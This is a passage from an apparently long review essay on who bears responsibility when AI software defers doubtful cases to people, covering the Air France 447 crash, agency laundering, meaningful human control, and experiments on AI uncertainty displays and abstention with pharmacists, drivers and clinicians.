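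The design of the aircraft made the pilots' task harder. Neither could feel what the other was doing with his stick, and for a time one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The wings should have met the air at an angle of about 3 degrees, and they would stall at 10. When the angle reached 41 degrees, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The aircraft hit the ocean four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

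Elish argues that the pilots had little real control, for reasons that predate the flight. Both junior pilots had flown mostly in highly automated aircraft, where they spent more time monitoring than flying. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. Under certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. French investigators also listed training and the aircraft's feedback to the crew among the causes, but American headlines concentrated on the pilots.

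In May 2026 the Paris appeal court came close to the opposite conclusion when it convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible", according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). In its published summary (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026), the court rejected the defence that only the pilots' errors caused the crash and found that Air France's failure to train crews for iced sensors contributed indirectly but certainly. According to Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash*, the court did not rule out pilot error but considered the crew insufficiently prepared for an "extremely complex failure".

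The ruling is not final. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), both companies plan to appeal, and a lower court had acquitted them in 2023 because it found no indisputable causal link between their errors and the crash. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and not about legal liability, so the conviction doesn't refute her argument. But it suggests that a moral crumple zone can be temporary, although the ruling came 17 years after the crash, which would be half of a radiologist's career.

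### How far the comparison with medicine holds

In both settings, automation does the routine work and a person takes over when conditions become difficult. This can make the person look less reliable than the machine. Suppose software decides 800 of 1,000 images alone and gets 8 wrong, then refers the 200 hardest to radiologists, who get 30 wrong. The software was right 99% of the time and the radiologists 85%, but the radiologists might have done just as well as the software on the easy images, and the software much worse on the hard ones.

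Silence can also mislead in both settings. The stall warning stopped when the danger was greatest. Some of the clinicians who left sick patients untreated in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment may have taken the AI's abstention as reassurance.

Most of the differences favour the doctor. The pilots had minutes, while a radiologist can usually compare earlier images, ask a colleague or call the patient back. Emergency doctors have less time, so their position is closer to the pilots'. Radiologists also see deferred cases every day, which gives them the practice the pilots lacked. But if the software handled all the easy images, radiologists could gradually lose their sense of what a normal one looks like. The software deferred Pell's image because it was ambiguous, not because a part had failed, and it gave the radiologist no misleading alarms.

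Public blame may work differently too. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose. By then, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer's software, and the press blamed the computer.

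A missed cancer also comes to light slowly and rarely makes the news. But the Therac-25's display gave its operators false information, while Pell's radiologist had the image itself. A reviewer who already knows where the cancer is will find it easier to see, so a review board may judge the radiologist harshly even if the newspapers never report the case.

### Agency laundering

A moral crumple zone can form without anyone intending it. In 2019 the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham described a related wrong called agency laundering. An organisation launders its agency when it gives a technology or process power over a decision and then lets that technology or process prevent people from demanding an account of the results. The organisation is still responsible, so there is no responsibility gap, but it has made its responsibility hard to see. Rubel, Castro and Pham's examples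 include the automated evaluation of teachers and risk scores in criminal sentencing.

A hospital would be laundering its choice through software if it set the lower cut-off high to save money, then told Pell that "the AI" had sorted the images. Deferral lets the hospital do the same through a doctor. It could truthfully say that a qualified radiologist reads every doubtful image, but leave out who decided which images count as doubtful. A hospital with the same software and staff would not be laundering its choice if it published the cut-offs and answered questions about them.

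### Meaningful human control

Having a person press a button at the end does not guarantee either of the two conditions that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 for meaningful human control over an automated system. The first, which they call tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. The second is that what the system does can be traced to at least one person who understands its capabilities and their own responsibility for its effects.

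Tracking fails at Pell's hospital if the committee comes to believe that missed cancers are much worse than it had assumed, but the cut-offs don't change because a workload target sets them. Tracing fails if the radiologist doesn't understand the software and nobody on the committee has considered what the cut-offs will do. The hospital could satisfy both conditions by deriving its cut-offs from an agreed ratio of harms and putting someone who understands the cut-offs in charge of them. On this account, deferral can locate responsibility by meeting these conditions, but not merely by including a doctor.

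Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, adapt the idea to medicine. They want clinical judgement to come first, and clinicians to keep their authority and not have automation forced on them. They also want the AI's outputs to be traceable and explainable, and its use to be transparent to patients. They base these requirements on the claim that AI cannot respond to a person's suffering or judge what is good for a particular patient. They accept that doctors fail in their duty if they refuse, without good reason, to use a tool that reduces errors. Most of the requirements protect the radiologist's authority over Pell's image, and only traceability and transparency would help anyone question the cut-offs.

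### Tigard and Danaher on the gap

Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, report his view that people routinely assign responsibility in complicated situations. If a dog injures someone, for example, its owner is responsible, even if the owner could not directly control the dog or foresee the harm. A hospital could be responsible for its software in the same way.

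The analogy works well for accountability and liability, but less well for blame. An owner who trained the dog carefully and kept it on a lead may have to apologise and pay, but few people would think worse of them. Matthias could accept this and reply that the gap is in blame. The disagreement is then about whether it matters that someone has to answer for a harm when nobody is to blame for it. Medicine already has harms like that, such as a rare reaction to a well-tested drug.

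John Danaher argues that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome. In a tragic choice, every option wrongs someone, as when two patients need the last intensive-care bed. Whoever chooses may feel guilty and be blamed, whichever option they pick. Letting a machine choose can spare them that, and Danaher thinks this relief sometimes outweighs the drawbacks of delegation.

If Danaher is right, deferral could send some of the wrong cases to people. But software usually defers because its confidence about a fact is low, which does not make a choice tragic. Pell's image had a right answer, and the radiologist missed it. With the intensive-care bed, software might predict both patients' chances precisely, and the choice would be just as terrible. A threshold on confidence therefore won't identify the choices he has in mind. Relieving the doctor of the choice also leaves the family of the patient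 who didn't get the bed with nobody to ask why.

### Why doctors might have to own treatment decisions

Parsons and Rodman would want a patient's family to have someone to ask about a decision. In a commentary that UVA Research News quotes at length, they argue that managing a patient's care has no single correct answer for an AI to find, because it involves choosing which risks that patient should accept. Patients often differ from the people in clinical trials, so good doctors often depart from the technically correct answer, and someone has to be accountable when they do. Parsons and Rodman also think accountability improves the decision, because a doctor who will be held responsible for the result weighs the options differently from a system with nothing to lose, and a doctor who expects to see the patient again considers how to preserve the relationship.

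Their argument is about treatment, and they expect AI to take on more of diagnosis. Pell's radiologist made a diagnostic judgement, perhaps without ever meeting her, so the argument supports having Pell's own doctor decide with her what to do about a doubtful finding more than it supports sending doubtful images to a radiologist. Having to answer for decisions can also make them worse, if a doctor who fears blame orders tests that protect the doctor more than the patient.

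Parsons and Rodman add that ownership is real "only when the clinician still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in its outcome, a condition that critics of deferral could accept. A doctor who signs sixty results without thinking would own none of them. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite an estimate that in 5% to 30% of decisions, clinicians make an error because they uncritically accept an AI's agreement with their first impression. Abstention at least avoids this error, because the AI gives no answer that could agree with the clinician's.

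### Sharing responsibility and diluting it

A doctor who shares responsibility with a committee still has a full duty to explain their own part. If a surgeon leaves a swab inside a patient and a nurse miscounts the swabs, each could have prevented the harm, and each must fully explain their own part to a review board. Compensation is different because it is a fixed amount that can be divided. If a patient is owed $100,000 and the hospital pays $60,000, the doctor owes only the remaining $40,000.

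Responsibility is diluted when dividing the work deprives people of control or knowledge that one person doing all of it would have had. If the nurse counts correctly but the hospital has provided no way to tell the surgeon that a swab is missing, both have an excuse. Dividing the work can also weaken people's sense of duty, if the surgeon and the nurse each take less care because they expect the other to catch mistakes. Whether an AI has that effect on doctors is an empirical question.

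Bleher and Braun use "diffusion of responsibility" more broadly, for any situation in which several parties could be responsible and nobody has settled which. Their example is a "digital tumor board", a neural network that learns from doctors' past decisions about breast cancer. It scores surgery, radiation and systemic therapy for each patient, and lists similar earlier cases. They imagine that a doctor disagrees with its recommendation but follows it because it has always been right before, and the patient is harmed. The doctor, the developers and the hospital could each be responsible.

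Bleher and Braun think that a gap arises only if people manage this situation badly, and that managing it well could even distribute responsibility more fairly. They recommend designing the software so that it can be monitored and controlled, involving patients and clinicians in its development, and setting up procedures for handling faults. These would include a way for patients to complain and possibly a shared compensation fund.

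This helps explain how the same software could leave responsibility clear in one hospital and obscure in another. But the argument is conceptual, and Bleher and Braun acknowledge that it is unclear how a digital tumor board would work in daily practice. The board also gives advice on every patient. If it deferred on difficult cases, the doctor could no longer say that they had followed its advice in those cases, but someone would have to answer for when it deferred. One risk of a shared fund is that it can compensate a patient without anyone having to explain what went wrong.

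### What each view predicts

Researchers can test some predictions of each view. If people assign responsibility according to control and knowledge, they should blame a doctor less for the same mistake when she had one minute to decide instead of ten, or when the hospital had withheld the cancer rate among deferred cases. If Elish is right, most of the blame should stay on the doctor either way.

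Parsons and Rodman's argument implies that doctors who expect to answer for a deferred case will weigh it more carefully and perhaps decide it more accurately. If deferral dilutes responsibility, they should take less care when they think the software or a colleague shares the task. To test this, researchers would have to give doctors the same cases under both conditions, because deferred cases are harder and would take longer anyway.

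Case records can help separate the other views. If Thompson's problem is present, investigations should list many causes but name no one as responsible. If Bleher and Braun are right, hospitals that put someone in charge of the cut-offs in advance should be able to ask that person to explain a serious miss, and should sometimes change the cut-offs afterwards. An organisation that is laundering its agency will tend to answer questions about cut-offs by pointing to the doctor's review, while one that is merely disorganised should disclose the cut-offs when asked.

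Matthias's and Tigard's views are harder to tell apart, because a hospital could agree to answer for a harm even if an investigator found that nobody could have foreseen it. Danaher's view implies that doctors will feel less distress when a machine makes their tragic choices. His view would be hard to defend if patients' families became worse off by at least as much as doctors benefited.

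## Experiments on showing users that an AI is uncertain

The mildest alternative to deferring a doubtful case is for the AI to give its advice with a sign of uncertainty, such as a percentage, a range or a phrase like "I'm not sure". Researchers have tested such signs on pharmacists, delivery drivers and members of the public. They usually study how the sign affects trust and whether it improves decisions, and the two effects often differ.

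### Why less reliance can be better

Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without flags, a user follows 72 of the right answers and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. With flags on the doubtful answers, the user follows 68 right answers and 6 wrong ones. The flags halve harmful reliance, meaning how often the user follows wrong answers, even though overall reliance also falls, from 84 cases to 74, and a questionnaire might well show lower trust.

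Whether the flags improve decisions depends on what the user does after rejecting the AI's answer. If every case is a yes-or-no question, anyone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one. The user is right 80 times without flags (72 + 8) and 82 times with them (68 + 14). If there are several possible answers, the user may replace a wrong answer with another wrong one. A user who finds the right answer in only half of the cases where they reject a wrong one is right 76 times without flags and 75 times with them. The flags could still be worth having if the six mistakes they prevented were the dangerous ones.

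An experiment therefore needs to report separately how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice.

### Pharmacists checking pills

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that compared AI advice with and without a display of the model's uncertainty. Thirty licensed US pharmacists compared photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images and accepted or rejected each bottle. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with AI advice. Fifteen saw "black-box" advice, four checkboxes that all turned green when the AI recommended accepting the bottle. The other fifteen saw the same checkboxes and a histogram of 50 probabilities from the model, in which a wide spread meant that the model was unsure which pill was in the bottle.

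The AI normally identifies over 98% of pills correctly, but the researchers selected images that lowered this to 79% so that the pharmacists would see enough errors. Three of the wrong identifications still led to the right recommendation, so the advice was right for 82 of the 100 bottles. The table shows how often the pharmacists made the correct decision. The figures without AI are averages for all correctly filled bottles and all misfilled ones.

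| The AI's advice | Bottles | No AI | Checkboxes only | With histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly accept | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Wrongly reject | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Rightly reject | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrongly accept | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |

Overall, the pharmacists were right 91.3% of the time alone, 94.2% with the checkboxes and 93.1% with the histogram. These percentages imply that the histogram group followed about 78 of the 82 pieces of right advice and about 2.5 of the 18 pieces of wrong advice, compared with about 80 and 3.5 in the checkbox group. The histogram group relied less on both right and wrong advice, as in the invented example, but here the pharmacists lost more from ignoring right advice than they gained from ignoring wrong advice.

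Lester and colleagues nevertheless prefer the histogram, because they think it protects patients when the AI wrongly advises accepting a misfilled bottle. Their direct evidence for this is weak, because each pharmacist saw only two such bottles. The histogram group's 83.3% was 25 correct decisions out of 30, and the checkbox group's 76.7% was 23. The 22 misfilled bottles that the AI correctly rejected are better evidence. On those, the histogram group made about 317 correct decisions out of 330, and the checkbox group made about 303.

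Choosing between the two displays is partly a value judgement, like setting a deferral threshold. For every 100 bottles, the histogram group let through about 1.1 fewer misfilled ones and needlessly rejected about 2.3 more good ones, so the histogram is better if dispensing the wrong drug is more than about twice as bad as an unnecessary second check. Few pharmacists would dispute that it is. But 24 of the 100 bottles in the trial were misfilled. If only 2 in 100 were misfilled and the pharmacists' error rates stayed the same, dispensing the wrong drug would have to be more than about 32 times as bad for the histogram to be better. Many pharmacists might accept that too, though it is less obvious.

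The histogram group also decided faster, by 0.3 to 1.9 seconds per bottle depending on the kind of advice, even though its display had more to read. However, this group was also younger, with an average age of 36 compared with 43 in the checkbox group, so the histogram may not explain all of the difference.

*The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) reports the trust ratings from the same trial. After each bottle, the pharmacists learned whether they had been right and rated their trust in the AI from "not at all" to "completely". Trust at the end was higher with the histogram (p = .04) on a one-tailed test, which considers only a difference in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would have given about .07. Average trust over the whole task was 76.9 out of 100 with the histogram and 70.3 without it, but with 30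 people that gap could easily be chance.

With the histogram, pharmacists' trust rose more after the AI rightly approved a bottle and fell more after it wrongly approved one, probably because the histogram had looked certain both times. But trust also fell when the AI rightly rejected a misfilled bottle. In 16 of those 22 cases the histogram showed a wide spread, and some pharmacists said that this made them doubt the tool. The histogram group also made clearly fewer mistakes than the checkbox group on these bottles, so the display seems to have reduced trust in the cases where it helped pharmacists most.

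### Wording, ranges and highlighted words

Small differences in how a language model words its doubt seem to affect how much people rely on its answers. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on a model's wrong answers if the answers began "I'm not sure, but...". An impersonal version of the same warning worked less well, according to a summary in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026). *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier research in which confident wording raised trust even in wrong answers.

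*Missing Pieces* (Chen, Sadeh and colleagues, 2024) describes a field study in which people had their own money at stake. It gave 51 gig drivers for apps such as Uber and DoorDash a tool that recommended working hours and estimated earnings. One group saw a single estimate for the week, and another saw a range from a bad week to a good one. A third group saw the same range with slightly more hedged wording, which described what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average instead of what "you" would earn. A fourth saw a single estimate for each day.

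The researchers expected ranges to lower trust by drawing attention to possible errors. But before the first day of driving, trust averaged 4.18 out of 5 with ranges, 3.34 with the single weekly estimate, and 3.37 with ranges in hedged wording. Drivers who saw the hedged ranges trusted the tool about as much as those who saw the single estimate, but they were more likely to keep using it. Their estimated reliance, from the study's model, was 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 for the single-estimate group. The reliance measure counted anyone who dropped out as not relying on the tool, and 18 of the 51 participants did not finish, so it may partly reflect people's willingness to keep answering surveys. Ranges also have a weakness as warnings. Three of the four drivers interviewed from the range groups said they paid more attention to the optimistic figure than to the average,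 at least to some extent.

By 2026 researchers were also asking where in a long answer to mark uncertainty. A language model's reply to a medical question may combine a well-known fact with a shaky inference, and a single warning for the whole reply doesn't show which is which. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 American graduates who did not work in medicine eight hard medical questions with answers written by a language model. Four of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw no sign of uncertainty, some saw a single bar for the whole answer, some saw a diagram showing the uncertainty of each reasoning step, and some saw text with a darker red background behind the words the model was less sure of. Everyone could click on links or search the web before deciding.

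Marking individual words raised agreement with the AI to 73% of cases, from 67% when people saw no uncertainty. Agreement rose for both right answers (from about 83% to 89%) and wrong ones (from about 52% to 57%), so accuracy did not improve. People may have agreed more because a paragraph with a few red words looks as though someone has checked the rest. The bar and the diagram hardly changed agreement, but they lowered people's confidence in their own final answers, from 4.25 out of 5 to 4.09 with the bar and 3.96 with the diagram.

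Participants who saw the diagram also checked the answers less often. They clicked on a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. But their searches were better targeted. They searched for 34% of the questions on which the AI was wrong and only 16% of those on which it was right, while the group without uncertainty showed no significant difference between the two. Even so, they got 65% of the questions right, against 66% without any display. The questions may have been too hard for lay people to answer with a web search.

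These results limit what we can conclude from the 2024 experiment on "I'm not sure, but...". Villavicencio and colleagues used similar questions and measures, and also recorded what people clicked. One of their displays increased reliance on wrong answers and another reduced checking, so a sign of uncertainty does not reliably make people more careful. But the displays differed in both format and detail, so it is hard to say whether the red shading or the focus on single words raised agreement.

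### When the displayed confidence is wrong

A confidence percentage is only useful if it is roughly accurate. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of inaccurate confidence. In the study, 126 people identified cities from photographs, choosing from three options before and after they saw an AI's suggestion. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

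| Average stated confidence | How often people adopted the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

When the AI's stated confidence was ten points too high or too low, people lost over a third of the benefit. They accepted more wrong advice when it was too high and rejected more correct advice when it was too low. Only just over a quarter of the people shown miscalibrated confidence noticed a problem.

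In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues disclosed whether the AI's confidence was too high or too low and gave feedback after each practice question. About three-quarters of the people whose AI was miscalibrated now recognised the problem. But they also trusted the AI's answers less, even though 70% were still right, and rejected more of the right ones, apparently because they took the warning about its confidence to apply to the whole system. They did not do significantly better overall.

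More practice may help users interpret an AI's stated confidence. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people recruited online watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's answer about which colour was most common and its stated confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their judgement was correct. The colours were equally common, so the stated confidence was the only clue. The AI was right half the time. Over 50 rounds, participants' accuracy rose from 62% to 86% when the confidence was centred correctly, from 55% to 87% when it was too high, and from 62% to 88% when it was too low.

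Li and Steyvers describe this learning with an equation that links the AI's stated confidence, c, to the accuracy a person attributes to it, v:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's baseline trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to changes in its confidence. After each round, both numbers shift in proportion to the gap between what the person expected and what happened. In the group that saw inflated confidence, b fell from about 0.6 to −1.9, while w rose from about 0.6 to about 2.8. With those averages, a person who saw a stated confidence of 60% would at first expect the AI to be right about 70% of the time, but by the end only about 32%. Baseline trust also changed faster after the AI's errors than after its successes, which makes sense because a confident mistake is the clearest evidence that the confidence is inflated.

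Learning was much harder for a group that saw reversed confidence, where a high percentage meant the AI was probably wrong. In this group, 44% of participants failed to reach 60% accuracy in the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. On average, those who failed had more or less stopped using the percentages, rather than continuing to trust the high ones.

Clinicians would rarely have such good conditions for learning. The participants got feedback within seconds, whereas Joan Pell's missed cancer took fourteen months to come to light. Their AI was wrong half the time, so they saw many informative errors. Its confidence scores also separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. A clinician who learned to discount a system's confidence would probably apply the same correction to every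 patient, even if the system was overconfident about only some groups. Unlike Li and Steyvers's participants, a clinician also has their own opinion to weigh against the AI's. People gained little from being told in the photograph task, which was closer to that situation.

Some designers try to fix the problem by explaining why the AI is unsure. In a small study reported in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts judged an AI's classifications of blood cells, first with an uncertainty score and then with an explanation of it. The explanations raised their confidence in right answers and lowered it in wrong answers that the AI had marked as uncertain. When the AI was wrong but showed little uncertainty, the effect was mixed, and in four cases an expert became more confident in the wrong answer because the explanation matched the expert's own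 doubts about the image. Apparently, an AI can gain credibility by pointing out what is difficult about a case, even when its answer is wrong. In a larger experiment with about 200 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explaining the uncertainty changed neither people's confidence in their decisions nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

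### Short tasks, lay samples and questionnaires

Most of these participants were lay people doing unfamiliar tasks for small sums. Li and Steyvers's experiment took a median of nine minutes and paid a bonus of one cent for each right answer. The pharmacists did a version of their own job, but the session lasted about an hour and their mistakes could not harm a patient.

Early effects on trust may also fade. The gig drivers at first trusted ranges more than the single weekly estimate, but after seven days of use, trust averaged 3.52 with ranges and 3.59 with the single estimate. With only the first survey, researchers would have concluded that ranges build trust.

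The pharmacists also saw far more errors than they would at work, because the AI misidentified one pill in five instead of its normal rate of about one in 65. At the normal rate, an average US community pharmacy, which dispenses about 1,215 prescriptions a week, would see about 19 such errors a week. An hour's trial can't show whether pharmacists would still look at the histogram after months of nearly always correct advice.

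Questionnaires can also miss differences in how often people follow an AI. In the first photograph experiment, people followed the overconfident AI far more often than the underconfident one, but their ratings of trust did not differ significantly. Medical research is exposed to this problem, since the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that 57 of its 140 studies measured trust, 41 of them by self-report. Only 17 observed behaviour, and 6 checked whether trust matched the AI's accuracy.

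A trial at the University of California, San Francisco, could fill part of the gap. *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes a plan for about 100 clinicians to assess eight written cases of chest pain or breathlessness. They will estimate the probability of five diagnoses before and after seeing an AI's predictions, which will be deliberately misleading in half of the cases. Only some predictions will come with 95% confidence intervals, to test whether intervals help clinicians recover from bad advice. The trial had not begun recruiting in May 2026, and no results appear to have come out since. The results will depend heavily on how wide the intervals are around misleading predictions, because a narrow interval around a wrong number could do more harm than no interval.

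## Experiments in which the AI withholds its answer

An AI that withholds a doubtful answer should protect people from it better than one that adds a warning, but most of the evidence for this comes from simulations. Suppose a doctor once read 100 X-rays without AI, and researchers now run new software on the same images. The software answers 80 and gets 76 right. For the 20 on which it abstains, the researchers look up the doctor's old readings, find that 14 were right, and report that the doctor and the software would together score 90%. But the doctor read those 20 images without knowing that the software had abstained, so the 90% holds only if knowing this would not have changed the doctor's accuracy.

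### A test with hospital clinicians

Jabbour and colleagues tested the assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. Nearly three-quarters were physicians, and most of the others were nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Each clinician worked through nine of 45 written cases adapted from the records of patients with acute respiratory failure. The cause could be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these, or none of them. Each case therefore required three decisions: whether to give antibiotics, diuretics and steroids. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's full record to establish the right answers.

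The clinicians saw the first three cases without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw the AI's scores for all three conditions. The remaining 134 saw only some of the scores, with the deferral message in place of the others.

Jabbour and colleagues wanted to study how people respond to abstention, not how well a particular abstention method works, so they used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. Real software can't identify its wrong predictions this way. The AI made 135 predictions, three for each patient. The researchers withheld 28, of which about three were right. The other 107, which both groups could see, were right 91% of the time.

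Clinicians in the abstention group also had to pass a knowledge check. They could continue only after choosing the correct statement out of three, which was that the AI might or might not believe the patient had the condition and that they should make their own assessment.

The table shows how clinicians treated the conditions covered by the 28 predictions. The rows come from separate statistical models, so their numbers aren't exactly consistent with each other.

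| | No AI | AI's prediction shown (mostly wrong) | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Abstention prevented nearly all of the extra unneeded treatments that wrong advice caused, but none of the extra missed treatments. Compared with having no AI, it left about 11 more patients untreated out of every 100 who needed a treatment, a statistically significant increase. Overall accuracy fell from 62% to 55%, but this change was not statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues think a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one in respiratory failure.

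Selective prediction still did best overall, because the predictions it showed helped clinicians. On the conditions for which it showed a prediction, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% for clinicians who saw every score and 83% for those whose AI sometimes abstained. The weighted average across all conditions was about 73% with no AI, 75% with every score shown and 77% with abstention. If clinicians had treated the withheld conditions as they did without AI, the last figure would have been about 79%. A simulation that assumed this would have predicted a gain of five or six points over working alone, but the actual gain was about four.

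The assumption matters more for deciding when software should abstain. In this experiment, a wrong prediction lowered accuracy from 62% to 50%, and a right one raised it from 76% to 81%. If abstention had no effect of its own, withholding a batch of predictions would improve accuracy if more than 29% of them were wrong. But accuracy was seven points lower when the AI abstained than when there was no AI. If the same drop occurs when the withheld prediction is right, more than 71% of the batch would have to be wrong for withholding to help.

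Software that abstains when its confidence is low would have difficulty meeting that standard. If its confidence is accurate and it always gives the likelier of two answers, even its least confident answers are wrong at most half the time. These estimates are too imprecise to set policy, and the correct predictions were mostly for easier decisions. But the estimates suggest that abstention would look less beneficial with real software than with the experiment's near-perfect mechanism.

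### Why the headline finding changed

The first version of the paper was more reassuring because it led with diagnosis, where abstention seemed to undo nearly all of the harm from wrong advice. Accuracy was 66% without AI, 56% with wrong advice and 64% with abstention. The latest version uses the same 259 clinicians, but its statistical model also accounts for differences between the three diseases, which changes these figures to 63%, 53% and 62%. It reports them in an appendix and leads with treatment, where abstention restored less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice.

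Jabbour and colleagues justify the change by arguing that treatments ultimately affect patients. That is reasonable, but they had registered diagnostic accuracy as the main outcome before collecting data. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% without AI to 46% with abstention, an increase that was not statistically significant. The evidence that abstention leads to more misses therefore depends on the treatment decisions. The first version had also reported the treatment result, but less prominently.

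The difference between the two outcomes is odd, because each diagnosis in the survey had one standard treatment. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a similar gap when radiology trainees received wrong AI advice. Trainees who had put a breast lesion in the right risk category still changed the patient's management to follow the AI's wrong estimate in 19.4% of cases. The reverse, a wrong category with the right management, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. Doctors may keep their diagnosis but lack the confidence to act on it. If so, experiments that measure only diagnosis will underestimate AI's influence on patients.

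### Why clinicians might miss more when the AI abstains

Despite the knowledge check, clinicians may have read the AI's abstention as "no disease". If so, they should have treated patients less often, giving fewer unneeded treatments and missing more needed ones. The diagnoses roughly fit that pattern. False positives fell from 28% without AI to 21% with abstention, and false negatives rose, although neither change was significant. The treatments don't fit, because clinicians gave unneeded ones about as often as without AI.

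Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the visible scores drew attention away from the hidden ones. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia may treat the heart and stop looking. This explanation fits the treatment results better because it gives no reason to expect fewer unneeded treatments. It also predicts that clinicians would miss a condition mostly when the AI showed a high score for a different one. The existing data could be used to test this, though they may include too few cases for a clear answer.

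Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the AI abstained, averaging 1.27 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.17 without AI and 1.20 when they saw every score. Jabbour and colleagues speculate that this perceived difficulty led clinicians to reason more slowly and analytically, which some research associates with more diagnostic errors. But such reasoning should have produced more errors of both kinds, and the increase was almost entirely in missed treatments.

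The order of the cases may also have contributed. The cases without AI always came first, so only the comparison between the two AI groups was properly randomised. Missed treatments rose by about ten points in both groups, as they would if clinicians became less inclined to treat as the survey went on. But that should also have reduced unneeded treatments, which didn't fall, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A third group that completed all nine cases without AI would have shown much more clearly whether the order mattered.

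Experience with decision support tools might protect clinicians from the effect. Among the 78 who had used such tools at work, treatment accuracy was 61% both without AI and with abstention. Among the other 181, it fell from 64% to 55%. If familiarity is the reason, training could solve much of the problem. But the comparison was exploratory, and the experienced clinicians were also older, more often men, and more often physicians. Clinicians counted as experienced if they reported using any "clinical decision support tool", which need not involve AI, and 18 of the 37 experienced clinicians in the abstention group used one rarely or never.

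### When a deferral message helped

In an earlier experiment, deferral improved people's decisions. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person judged 80 images, all of which the AI's deferral rule would have sent to a human. The screen showed only a message that the AI had deferred for 20 images, only the AI's prediction for another 20, both for 20, and neither for 20. Participants were right 61.9% of the time with only the deferral message and 58.4% with neither.

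Seeing the AI's prediction made people less accurate on average. Bondi and colleagues had chosen the images so that the AI was right on exactly half of them. Showing its prediction alone raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points when the AI was right, but lowered it by 8.7 when the AI was wrong. The researchers attribute the larger drop to the same images being hard for both people and the AI. Without seeing its prediction, people already agreed with the AI on 70% of the images it got right, so there were few mistakes for the prediction to correct. They agreed with it on only 45% of the images it got wrong, so there were more correct answers that a wrong prediction could change.

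This supports both hiding a doubtful prediction and announcing the deferral. Bondi and colleagues think participants took the message as a sign that an image was difficult and concentrated harder, though the study didn't record how long they spent. Jabbour and colleagues also propose that people think harder about deferred cases, but they use the idea to explain why clinicians did worse.

Both could be right. People paid a flat £7 to judge 80 photographs could probably try harder, and looking longer may reveal an antelope on the horizon, whereas the clinicians may already have been trying hard. People also answered only one question per photograph, so no other prediction was on the screen to distract them from the one the AI had withheld.

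Bondi and colleagues report overall accuracy but not how often people missed an animal, so the deferral message could have changed the type of error in their study as well. They doubt that their specific results would hold for other datasets, tasks or levels of expertise. When they gave the same survey to two experts who worked with the Serengeti images, both did better with the deferral message, but the other effects differed from those in the main group.

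### What abstention does to later advice

Abstention can also change how people respond to later advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 people to make eight personal-finance decisions with AI advice. For roughly half of them, the AI abstained on two decisions in the middle. Everyone then received the same kind of advice on the last two. Among people who rated their financial skill highly, those who had seen the AI abstain accepted the later advice 53% of the time, while those whose AI always advised accepted it 38% of the time. Among everyone else, acceptance was 68% with abstention and 73% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

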